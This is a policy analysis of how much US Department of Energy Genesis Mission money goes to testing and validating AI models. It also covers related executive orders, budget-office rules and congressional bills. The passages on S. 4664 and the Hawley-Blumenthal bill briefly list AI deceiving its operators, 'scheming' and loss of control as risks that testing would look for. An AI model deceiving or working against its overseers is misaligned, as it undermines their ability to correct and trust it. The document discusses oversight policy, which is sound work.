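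The money is harder to estimate because the July announcement gave no total, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* points out. The call offered $500,000 to $750,000 for a nine-month "Phase I" award. If every July project except the $60 million nuclear one received an award of that size, the total was between $199 million and $268 million, and the nine assurance projects received $4.5 million to $6.8 million, or 2.3% to 2.5% of it. AIP's reporting implies a higher total of about $300 million, but the share would hardly change if the extra money was spread evenly.

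The July share depends heavily on whether the nuclear award, which is probably Prometheus, belongs in *E*. The American Nuclear Society describes a project to halve the time it takes to develop a reactor and the cost of operating one, with people kept involved in the AI workflows. Such a project could reasonably spend a lot on validation. If it belongs in *E* and *w* is 0.3, about $18 million of the award goes to assurance, roughly three times what all nine dedicated projects receive, and the most the July share could be rises from 4% to 13%.

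### October 2026 and the awards from 2024

In October the department added the 12 larger "Phase II" awards described earlier, worth $159 million, and six more small ones. Ten of the 12 have titles that don't indicate any assurance work. The other two are uncoded and count only towards *T*.

The best candidate for *E* is MOAT-Core, Berkeley Lab's shared platform for running accelerators autonomously, because software should be tested before it controls an accelerator. But the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the platform only as a way to run and design accelerators faster and more efficiently. Including it at the average award size gives an October share of 2.5% if *w* is 0.3, and leaving it out gives zero.

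The average Phase II award is $13 million, about twice what all nine dedicated projects from July probably received together.

For a rough comparison with an earlier round, the Department of Energy (2024) announced $68 million in September 2024 for 11 projects on AI for science. One of the call's five topics was training models across institutions while keeping their data private, according to a university summary, NJIT's *Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Science*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL projects included in $67 million from DOE for AI in science* lists six of the projects, five of which are about capability, such as translating old scientific code or designing efficient hardware.

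The sixth project develops privacy-preserving federated learning for "trustworthy" foundation models. It could count as *D* because it protects data. But it also adds a capability, since it lets laboratories train larger models on data they could not otherwise pool. AI4S-PPFL's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Science*, the project's own page, lists both efficiency and privacy among its aims. If the project received an average amount, about $6 million, its contribution to the 2024 share is 9% when coded as *D* and between 0.5% and 3% when coded as *E*. The codes for the other five projects could raise the 2024 share.

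The 2024 result therefore depends on how one project is classified. Both calls had one main assurance topic, but the 2024 call had five topics in all and the 2026 call had 21, so the 9% is not evidence that the department cared more about assurance in 2024.

### The range

| Awards | *T* | *D* | *E* | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | None | $70 million to $106 million | 1% to 10% |
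| July 2026, by projects | 278 projects | 9 | 17 | 3.5% to 5% |
| July 2026, by estimated money | $199 million to $268 million | $4.5 million to $6.8 million | $9 million to $73 million | 2.5% to 13% |
| October 2026, Phase II | $159 million | None | Up to $13 million | 0% to 2.5% |
| September 2024 | $68 million | Up to $6 million | Up to $6 million | 0.5% to 9% |

The three Genesis rounds total $680 million to $750 million. Dedicated projects account for 0.7% to 0.9% of that, and the full range is roughly 1% to 9%. The estimate for dedicated projects is firmer because it depends on titles and the size of Phase I awards, but not on *w*.

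The upper figure could still be too low. One July project at Los Alamos, "AI-Guided Creep-Fatigue Life Prediction for Fusion Structural Materials", closely resembles the reactor model in the earlier sections. Its title doesn't mention assurance, so it isn't counted as assurance here. But its team can hardly predict the life of a metal part without checking some predictions against measurements. If each of the 269 July projects outside *D* spent 5% of its money on such checks, the share by projects would rise from 3.5% to 8%.

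Better data may become available. The award lists are recommendations, and once the department makes an award, it publishes the abstract and exact amount in its award database. The abstracts would settle many of the ambiguous cases, but they would probably not be enough to determine *w*, since a scientist who both trains and tests a model rarely records the hours separately.

### What distorts the count

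Counting supercomputers in a programme's total can make its assurance share look tiny, even if the assurance work is unchanged. In the invented example, adding $1.2 billion of computers to *T* would cut the upper estimate from 8% to 1.6%. Testing also uses supercomputers, and the cost of that computing time appears under facilities. Oak Ridge's Photon, for example, uses Frontier to search for weaknesses. It is therefore best to leave hardware out of both assurance spending and the total, as the award lists mostly do.

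**Science that involves little AI.** Three of the five projects on the $47.6 million December list have titles about quantum physics and chemistry that do not mention AI. Including them makes *T* larger and the share smaller. The line between AI and other science was also unclear in 2024. Later that September, the Department of Energy announced another $87 million for nine laboratory computing awards with "a significant focus on AI", according to its *Office of Science Selections from Funding Opportunity Announcements* (2024). Adding them to the $68 million would cut the 9% estimate to 4%.

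The count omits work funded from other budgets. NNSA pays for part of the Genesis platform and for its own AI projects. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Projects* page lists "AI4NS" projects, presumably AI for nuclear security, separately from the awards counted here. Some of that work is classified, and outsiders cannot tell whether assurance makes up a larger or smaller share of it than of the counted awards. A larger share is plausible because weapons laboratories have long validated simulations. The count also omits laboratory-directed research, Livermore's testbed for electricity companies and the time that laboratory scientists spend testing commercial chatbots.

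Four July project titles contain the word "safe" in some form, but none of these projects is among the nine dedicated ones. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) promises "safer" facilities from the $60 million nuclear award. Counting that award as AI safety for this reason would put the July share at 25% or more.

A Phase I award lasts nine months and a Phase II award three years, so adding their amounts together understates the dedicated projects' share of spending in any one year. Of the $68 million announced in 2024, only $20 million came from that year's budget, and the rest depended on future appropriations.

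### The British comparison

The United Kingdom funds the two kinds of work more separately. Its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' most capable models and studies how to make them safer, has put its funding at about £66 million a year. The government's AI for Science Strategy, published in November 2025, came with up to £137 million, so one year of the institute's funding is nearly half that amount. In the United States, CAISI could receive at most $10 million for 2026, about 3% of the December Genesis awards alone.

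Some of the contrast comes from what each total includes. Britain has also promised £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, and adding this to the science strategy's total reduces the British ratio from 48% to 7%. The American ratio would also fall if the cost of Genesis's computers were included.

The comparison shows that a government with a much smaller science budget can support a public testing body several times the size of CAISI. Neither ratio measures how well scientists check their own models. The British institute, like CAISI, works mainly on general commercial systems, so a British laboratory that trained a model of irradiated steel would still have to pay for validation itself.

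### Should assurance have its own budget line?

In 2024 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, far more than 9%. Their proposal concerned very capable general systems, and a model that suggests battery materials for testing does not obviously need as much. The right share depends on the consequences of a model's errors, so a single percentage may not suit all of Genesis.

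A separate budget line for assurance would pay for work that no single project has much reason to fund. A new method for detecting trojans would help every laboratory, but the reactor team would bear the whole cost of developing it. The same is true of a shared set of irradiation tests that nobody may use for training. The National Academies recommended collecting data specifically for validation, but it is unclear who would do this without dedicated funding. A separate line would also allow testing by people who did not build the model. NNSA's separate funding for verification and validation is a useful precedent.

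A separate budget line is easy to cut, though, because an official can remove it without affecting any scientific project. Specialists in adversarial attacks may also know nothing about steel, and the reactor team may come to think of testing as another office's job.

The Mission's leaders prefer to build assurance into the work. Darío Gil says red-teaming has been part of it from the start, and the December announcement promises validated models throughout. One advantage is that a metallurgist who cleaned the data, for example, is the person most likely to notice an absurd prediction. But teams on a fixed budget must choose between testing and progress. The suggested measures of Phase I success in the March call include predictive power, faster discovery and better performance with more data or computing. Showing predictive power requires some testing, and teams may propose other measures,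 but none of the suggested measures covers how or when a model fails. Teams have nine months to earn a much larger award, so they will probably spend that time on what the reviewers look for.

Relying on companies and CAISI would cost the department least, and repeating all the tests that companies already run on the general models laboratories use would be wasteful. But neither companies nor CAISI has much reason to test how accurate a model is on neutron damage in steel. In its March call for proposals, the department argued that commercial coding tools lacked the trustworthiness and the verified, reproducible results that scientific software needs. Commercial models have improved since then, but laboratories still have to test them on their own problems.

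The best arrangement is probably a modest separate budget line for shared methods, shared test data and independent checks, with each project's budget covering the tests that only its own scientists can design. Most parts of this arrangement already exist. Topic 20 is in effect a small separate line, although it covers security much better than safety and gives its teams only nine months.

Teams with Phase I awards have until 17 December 2026 to apply for Phase II. If one of the nine dedicated projects won a Phase II award of average size, the money for dedicated assurance would roughly triple. The department could ask every applicant to state how much of the proposed budget is for finding out where the model fails. Teams would have some incentive to exaggerate, but reviewers could compare the figure with the work plan. The department would then have its first estimate of *w*.

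## What the executive branch has said about oversight

How much a Genesis team spends on testing depends partly on what the rules require. Since 2023 the White House has issued two major orders, a national plan and a set of budget-office rules that affect AI at the laboratories. They contain detailed requirements on security and on dangerous commercial models, but very few on the accuracy of a laboratory's own scientific models.

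### The 2023 order and what survived it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to cover "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do.

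The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department how they protected the weights of their most powerful models and what red-team tests had found. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. A biological model trained with 8.4 × 10²² calculations, as in the 7-billion-parameter example given earlier, would have been just below the lower threshold. The order did not define "company", so it was unclear whether the contractors that run laboratories had to report.

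The order also promoted capability work. It directed the Energy Department to develop tools for building science foundation models and to seek partners for training these models on its computers.

| Task for the Energy Department | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start a pilot programme to train 500 researchers | 27 February 2024 | Launched with the National Science Foundation |
| Set up an office to coordinate AI across programmes and laboratories | 27 April 2024 | Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, still at work in October 2025 |
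| Plan evaluation tools and testbeds | 26 July 2024 | Laboratories were testing commercial models by 2024, and work on testbeds continues |
| Review its data for anything that could help someone make weapons | 180 days after guidelines that were due on 26 July 2024 | Deadline fell after the order's revocation |

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The data reviews, which were meant to cover the mosaic effect described earlier, would not have been due until two days later, even if their guidelines had come out on time. Ten months later the Genesis Mission began to pool federal scientific data, which made such reviews more useful.

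The revocation ended the companies' duty to report and the Department of Energy's deadlines, but much of the testing continued because it relied on voluntary arrangements. NNSA's work with Anthropic continued under the new administration, as did the TRAINS taskforce. The department still lists adversarial testing, testbeds and privacy tools among its activities, now under the heading "Responsible SI".

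### The AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, covered several of the same subjects as the revoked order, but as recommendations. It calls for "fundamental advancements" in robustness, control and interpretability (understanding why a model gives a particular output), according to AIP. It recommends that the Energy Department and NIST support model testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes a research programme on interpretability and control, led by the military research agency DARPA. The plan proposes guidelines to help each agency evaluate models for its own work, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*.

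For the national laboratories, the plan also recommends automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely. It argues that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can run more experiments. Building these laboratories is capability work, but it could also help validate AI predictions, because more experiments would expose more wrong ones.

Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing advanced models for national-security risks, but noted that the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence in August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Agencies made the most progress where they only had to issue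 a document, and less where they needed money from Congress.

More money seems to have gone to the plan's recommendations on capability than to those on interpretability, robustness and evaluation. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of remotely programmable laboratories, of which it will pay $380 million. CAISI, which has published several of the model evaluations the plan asked for, could receive at most $10 million for 2026. The Wilson Center's audit gives dollar figures for retraining workers and upgrading the power grid but none for interpretability or robustness, though agencies may have spent money on these that it does not mention. The nine dedicated assurance projects chosen within Genesis in July 2026 fit the plan's aims, but together they probably received less than $7 million.

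### The Genesis order, clause by clause

Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission, cites the Action Plan's support for AI in science but does not repeat its recommendations on robustness or interpretability. The text in the Federal Register gives the Secretary of Energy a series of deadlines. The main ones are:

| Due | Task | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges | 26 published, later expanded to 33 |
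| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models, with records of their origin, and plan how to add outside datasets securely | No plan on the Mission's front page or news list |
| 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and the standards they need | No review on those pages |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | Recorded demonstration on 22 July |
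| 24 November 2026 | Send the President the first annual report | Fact sheet and web summary, but no formal report |

The order requires the Secretary to ensure that the Platform meets security requirements on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. It sets no deadline for this and names nobody to check compliance.

The department must apply the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" to users and collaborators, which could conflict with the aim of quick access. FedScoop reports that the Platform's single sign-on uses a "federated identity", which normally means that a user's own institution confirms who they are. If so, the vetting is only as reliable as that done by the least careful of several hundred institutions, unless the department adds its own checks.

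**Data and intellectual property.** Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data and models. The department must also write policies on ownership and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. Strong protection for trade secrets may attract companies, but it could let a partner withhold the weights or training data that a laboratory needs for thorough testing.

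The order sets no numerical targets for performance. Zhang reported that when Congress asked Darío Gil in December 2025 how he would judge success, he named computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt the models. A team could do well on all four measures without knowing how often its model fails on unfamiliar cases, such as an alloy absent from its training data.

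The annual report must cover six subjects: the state of the Platform, integration across laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships with companies, and any further powers or help the Mission needs. The list does not include model failures or security breaches. The report goes to the President through his science adviser and budget director, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

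The order does not require a laboratory to test a model for safety before releasing it, to measure its robustness, or to let independent scientists examine it. Detailed test procedures would be unusual in an executive order, and an agency can write its own, but the order does give detailed instructions on partnerships and intellectual property. The 2023 order also did not require laboratories to validate their scientific models, since its evaluation tools were for detecting threats.

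The model tests in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 are voluntary and concern hacking ability, so the order did not fill the gap. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises defending government networks, including through Department of Homeland Security directives that help agencies obtain AI security tools.

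### Why the budget-office rules mostly miss the laboratories

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the strictest general rules on federal AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to identify "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions like those it will face, assess its likely effects and arrange an independent review. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

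An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the officer certifies them.

These rules would suit the reactor model well, but most laboratory work falls outside them. The legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, which include 16 of the 17 laboratories. The rules also exempt AI that is part of a national security system and AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research is meant to develop a particular application for an agency.

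There is some room for argument, because the rules cover AI developed "by or on behalf of" an agency. A contractor that builds a tool for federal officials to use probably cannot escape them by pointing to the definition. For the reactor model, the likely results are:

| Use of the reactor model | Do the OMB rules apply? |
|---|---|
| A laboratory screens alloys for a research project | No |
| A laboratory builds a version for federal officials to use when approving reactor parts | Probably |
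| A laboratory decides when to replace a part in its own research reactor | Probably not, but its contract and nuclear safety rules apply |
| A private company decides to keep a part in service | No, but nuclear regulation applies |
| NNSA uses the model within a classified weapons system | No |

The research exemption is reasonable, since a scientist should not need an impact assessment before trying a new neural network. It becomes a problem when people start to rely on a research model for safety decisions, because officials may not learn that its use has changed.

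The exemption also limits what the public can see. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI used for basic or applied research. An inventory could therefore omit a research model that predicts when steel will crack.

The rules replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum but kept much of its structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies still have chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories.

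### The department's own AI board

The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) explains how the department applies these rules. The Deputy Secretary leads its AI Governance Board, with the chief AI officer as deputy. All members must be federal employees. Laboratory staff may give individual advice but may not take part in decisions, and the board must avoid inviting the same outsiders regularly. These limits protect the board's independence from the contractors it might need to restrain, but they also keep the people who best understand the models from attending regularly.

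The board has to meet only once a year. A nine-month Phase I project could begin and end between two meetings, so someone else has to provide daily oversight. A separate working group helps identify high-impact AI, using a checklist and relying largely on officials to report their own systems. Self-reporting is less likely to reveal a risky tool when its owner thinks it is safe.

The Department of Energy's AI governance fits office work better than science. The *DOE AI Strategy* (2025) describes AI that helps officials choose sites, issue permits and review compliance. A permitting tool of this kind counts as federal AI use and may face the full set of checks, but a much more complicated model of reactor steel does not face them.

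Two of the board's tasks could still help the laboratories. One is to promote industry bodies that develop nuclear quality standards for AI, which the reactor team could use. The other is to advise on a coordinated annual budget request for all of the department's AI research, development and use. A public version of that request, with assurance listed separately, would replace much of the guesswork in the estimates above.

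### Conditions on the 2026 awards

The Department of Energy could also require testing as a condition of funding. A summary of its March 2026 call for proposals lists the topics, award sizes and deadlines, and says that successful models may become part of the American Science Cloud. The summary includes no general condition on safety or validation. Some individual challenges are more demanding. One calls for data systems with "robust access controls and end-to-end audit logs", according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*. The cybersecurity topic described earlier also had testing requirements.

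The call was much firmer about partnerships. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing practitioner, notes that industry partners had to supply binding letters of commitment, whereas earlier calls accepted non-binding letters of support. The department can therefore impose strict conditions when it considers them important.

Reviewers can still reject a proposal with a poor testing plan, since merit review covers the soundness of the method. But according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. The department also advertised publicly for reviewers. Lockwood suspects that most of the usual experts had conflicts of interest because they were applicants. A standard question about validation would help reviewers compare proposals under this pressure. The department plans to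 amend or replace the call in fiscal 2027 and could add one then.

### The missing first-year report

The first annual report was due on 24 November 2026. That day the Department of Energy updated its fact sheet, in which it reports 369 institutions and 20 participating agencies and states that the Lux supercomputer came online in less than a year. By 3 December the department's Genesis page had a "One Year" summary but no formal report, and the Mission's news list had no mention of one. The Secretary may have sent the report privately, which would satisfy the order.

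A fact sheet is a poor substitute because the department chooses what goes in it. The order calls for an account of progress on integration and of "needs or recommendations", which would presumably include some of what has gone badly.

### Does more process slow science down?

The administration mainly argues that government already adopts AI too slowly. When the budget office issued its 2025 rules, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Energy Department staff, for example, cannot use some advanced commercial AI tools because the tools are still waiting for approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

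A two-month safety review would take up more than a fifth of a nine-month Phase I award. Gil prefers to release early versions and improve them as problems appear, as he described in FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. For software that suggests experiments, this is probably better than a long approval process, because users find faults that a committee would miss.

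Gil also argues that the country is in a race. According to Zhang, he told Congress that AI can speed up some work by 100 to 10,000 times, and that a faster adversary would be "1,000x better". This overstates the case, because a faster calculation does not speed up the rest of a project equally. If qualifying a new alloy takes ten years, one of them for computing, then computing a thousand times faster saves slightly less than a year. The other nine years are for making, irradiating and testing samples, and a bad prediction can waste several of those years.

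People who want more oversight can accept much of the argument about bureaucracy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that unpredictable behaviour is unacceptable in defence and intelligence work because even developers often cannot explain a model's output. That reasoning justifies strict tests for some uses but does not require them for every model. Vought also told agencies to keep precautions proportionate to the risk, so the disagreement is partly about who decides which uses are risky and when they make that decision.

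Oversight matters most where the Genesis Mission aims to speed up testing itself. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes a challenge to use AI agents to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The agents are to work with validated simulations, a sensible precaution. But if certification relies partly on AI, a later test is less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, so someone has to establish the AI's reliability beforehand.

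The department could require this without a new executive order by writing the budget office's practices for high-impact AI into its laboratory contracts and applying them only when a model starts to inform a safety decision. The reactor team could then explore ten thousand alloys without extra paperwork, but would need an independent review before an engineer relied on the model to keep a part in service.

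## What Congress and federal auditors have asked for

Congress can require laboratories to test their AI models and reserve money for the tests. It listed this kind of research in a 2020 law but reserved no money for it. Members have since introduced bills to create larger AI programmes at the Energy Department, some with detailed provisions on risk, but none has become law. For the fiscal 2027 budget, the appropriations committees have asked mainly about the Genesis Mission's cost.

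### The 2020 authorisation

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence authorisation law, set up an AI research programme across the Energy Department. It authorised $200 million for fiscal 2021, rising each year to $262 million for fiscal 2025, or roughly $1.15 billion in all.

One of the programme's topics is trustworthy AI, which the law divides into explaining how algorithms reach their results, finding and reducing bias, and "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". The last category covers nearly everything the reactor team would need to do to check its model. But the law sets no minimum spending for any topic, so the department can comply while spending almost all the money on capability.

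The funding authorisations expired in September 2025, eight weeks before the President created the Genesis Mission. Congress often funds programmes after their authorisations expire, so the lapse did not stop the Mission.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664). It would have created a programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), with four parts: training data, computers, "safe and trustworthy" models, and the adaptation of those models to particular problems. Genesis now does much of the same work through the American Science Cloud, ModCon and its project awards.

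As introduced, the bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. It reserved at least $240 million a year for research centres (at least eight, with at least $30 million each) and at least $240 million a year for education and training (10% of the total). It also created a programme on AI risk but set no minimum for it, so that programme would have had to compete with supercomputers for the remaining money.

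Under the bill's risk programme, the Secretary of Energy would have consulted defence, intelligence, homeland security and commerce officials and listed dangers, including at least seven abilities of AI systems. Five concern information, weapons, hacking and public trust, such as helping someone design a nuclear weapon or write malware. The other two concern the AI's own behaviour: deceiving a human operator or working against the operator's goals, and acting autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The bill also called for research on "alignment", which it defined as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions.

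This list suits a chatbot or an agent better than the reactor model. Overestimating the toughness of steel involves neither deliberate deception nor autonomous action. The bill separately called for research on reliability, which could have covered such errors.

The bill defined a foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. It then told the Secretary to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, which, read literally, meant building dangerous ones. The wording closely follows the 2023 executive order's definition of a dual-use model, but that definition was meant to identify models the government should watch.

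The Senate energy committee sent a rewritten bill to the full Senate in November 2024. The new text kept the eight centres and the plan to train 500 researchers, but dropped the $2.4 billion, the minimum for each centre and the 10% for training. It also added two dangers to the list: vulnerability to data theft or tampering by hackers, and any other emerging risk the Secretary identified.

The committee also added a section on foreign visitors. According to the bill's findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The department's counterintelligence office would have advised laboratories about risky visitors, and Congress would have received a quarterly count of how often laboratories acted against that advice. This was the only section of the rewritten bill that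 authorised money.

Both versions of the bill would have required an annual report to Congress on spending under each programme. The risk work was a separate programme, so the report would probably have given a yearly figure for it. That figure would have left out the tests each project runs on its own model, but it would still have been more than the department publishes now. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

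### A smaller House bill

In September 2024 Representatives Brandon Williams, a Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, a Democrat, introduced the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (H.R. 9671). It would have rewritten the 2020 programme and authorised $300 million a year for fiscal 2025 to 2030, an eighth of what the Senate bill first proposed.

| Law or bill | Money authorised | Provisions on assurance | Outcome |
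|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | $200 million to $262 million a year, 2021 to 2025 | Lists safety, robustness, verification and validation as research topics | In force, but the authorised sums have expired |
| S. 4664, as introduced | $2.4 billion a year for five years | Risk programme with seven named dangers, research on reliability and alignment | Replaced by the committee's text |
| S. 4664, as rewritten | No amount for AI | The same, with two more dangers | Lapsed in January 2025 |
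| H.R. 9671 | $300 million a year, 2025 to 2030 | The 2020 topics, a list of risks for the Secretary to draw up, guidance on safe research | Lapsed in January 2025 |

The House bill required at least two AI research institutes and a testbed for energy-efficient data centres. It also required the Secretary to write guidance on how to conduct research ethically, safely and responsibly at the laboratories. For the reactor model, this bill was arguably the better of the two, because it named validation as a research topic in its own right. Like the other three texts, however, it reserved no money for assurance.

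### Bills to make testing compulsory

Other members saw the laboratories mainly as a place to test companies' AI. The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), a bill summary from Senator Luján's office, argued that the Energy Department was the only federal agency with the computers and data to build and test advanced AI systems. The bill, which did not become law, would have had the department and NIST develop shared testbeds.

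Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further in September 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require anyone developing an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. On request, the developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

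The department would run classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, independent assessors. It would look for loss of control, "scheming" (an AI system deceiving its designers or operators), use as a weapon and threats to critical infrastructure. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The Secretary would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

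The bill sets no pass mark, so a company could release a system that did badly on every test, provided it took part and supplied what the department asked for. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) notes the White House's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. That objection is weaker against a requirement to take part in tests than against a licensing requirement. But the bill sets no time limit for testing, so a slow evaluation could still delay a release.

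Some of its definitions are too broad to be useful. For example, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would count. The department would have to separate thousands of such cases from the few that matter.

The threshold would exclude almost anything a laboratory trains. At the speed of its best AI runs, Argonne's entire Aurora machine would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used less than a thousandth of that many calculations. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it, so updating the threshold as training methods change would be slow.

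The bill authorises no money. The department would need the same cleared scientists who now test commercial models voluntarily, and probably many more. It would also police companies that supply the Genesis Mission with computing time and models. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill eight weeks before the President created the Mission, when this conflict of interest was smaller. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

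### Putting Genesis into law

Mike Kennedy, a Republican from Utah, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) eight days after the President signed the Genesis order. The bill would give the order "the force and effect of law". That would prevent a later president from cancelling the Mission without Congress, as President Trump did with the 2023 AI order. The bill's entry in AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two co-sponsors, both Republicans, and no action after introduction.

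That permanence would help scientists plan ten years of work. But if Congress gave the Mission a legal basis by adopting the order as it stands, the order's gaps would also become permanent. The order does not require tests of a model's accuracy or robustness, and it sends the annual report to the President but not to Congress.

Darío Gil told FedScoop in November 2026 that the Mission cannot reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He has been giving members demonstrations and offering technical assistance to the relevant committees. Because he needs its active support, Congress has some bargaining power and could ask for regular figures on testing in return for a stable budget.

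### What the spending committees have written

Congress can instruct the department more quickly through the reports that accompany spending bills, but the fiscal 2027 cycle is the first in which both committees have had time to consider Genesis.

| Fiscal year | House committee's report | Senate committee's report or draft | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | July 2024 | August 2024 | Congress extended the 2024 law and its instructions |
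| 2026 | July 2025 | 24 November 2025 | A full-year law in January 2026 |
| 2027 | May 2026 | November 2026 | Unsettled |

Neither the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) nor the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) led to a final law, so any instructions on AI in them lost most of their influence. In the next cycle, the House committee reported its bill four months before Genesis existed. The Senate draft came out the day the President signed the Genesis order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

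The House committee supports the Mission for 2027, and its chairman, Tom Cole, listed that support among the bill's achievements, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The bill would give the Office of Science's advanced computing programme $1.18 billion, $59 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee. The House committee also wants more detail on Genesis's costs and infrastructure needs, while the Senate draft proposes a ceiling of about $467.8 million across three offices.

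Both requests cover spending but not how well the models work. The ceiling could reduce assurance work, because a programme manager close to the limit has to choose between funding a new model and funding independent tests of an old one, and the new model is easier to show to Congress. A ceiling also gives officials a reason to describe Genesis work as ordinary research, whereas until now they have had some reason to describe ordinary research as Genesis work. The ceiling's effect will therefore depend as much on how "Genesis-related" work is defined as on the amount.

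### When an instruction is binding

Committee reports and explanatory statements are not usually binding, but Congress can make part of one binding by referring to it in the law itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained how this works in its June 2026 legal decision *Department of Energy*.

The 2024 spending law required the Energy Department to spend its money as specified in one column of a table in the explanatory statement. GAO concluded that the amounts in that column have the force of law, because the reference was clear and anyone could look up the figures. Congress then funded 2025 by extending the 2024 law, so the same amounts applied for another year.

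| Where Congress puts the instruction | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| The text of the law | Yes |
| Amounts in a table that the law tells the agency to follow | Yes |
| The prose of a committee report or explanatory statement | Usually not |

The Genesis ceiling would therefore be binding if it appeared in the final law or in a table of this kind, but closer to strong advice if it appeared only in the prose of a statement. Likewise, if Congress added a table row for assurance (testing and validating AI models), the department could not legally spend that money on supercomputers. Ten per cent of the proposed ceiling, the share that S. 4664 first reserved for training people, would be about $47 million, whereas the nine dedicated assurance projects chosen in July 2026 probably received less than $7 million.

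GAO wrote its decision because Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray had noticed that some of the department's figures did not match the law. For example, the department listed geothermal energy's "enacted" funding for 2025 as $488 million, when the table allowed $118 million. GAO found discrepancies in six accounts, including Science, which funds the Office of Science.

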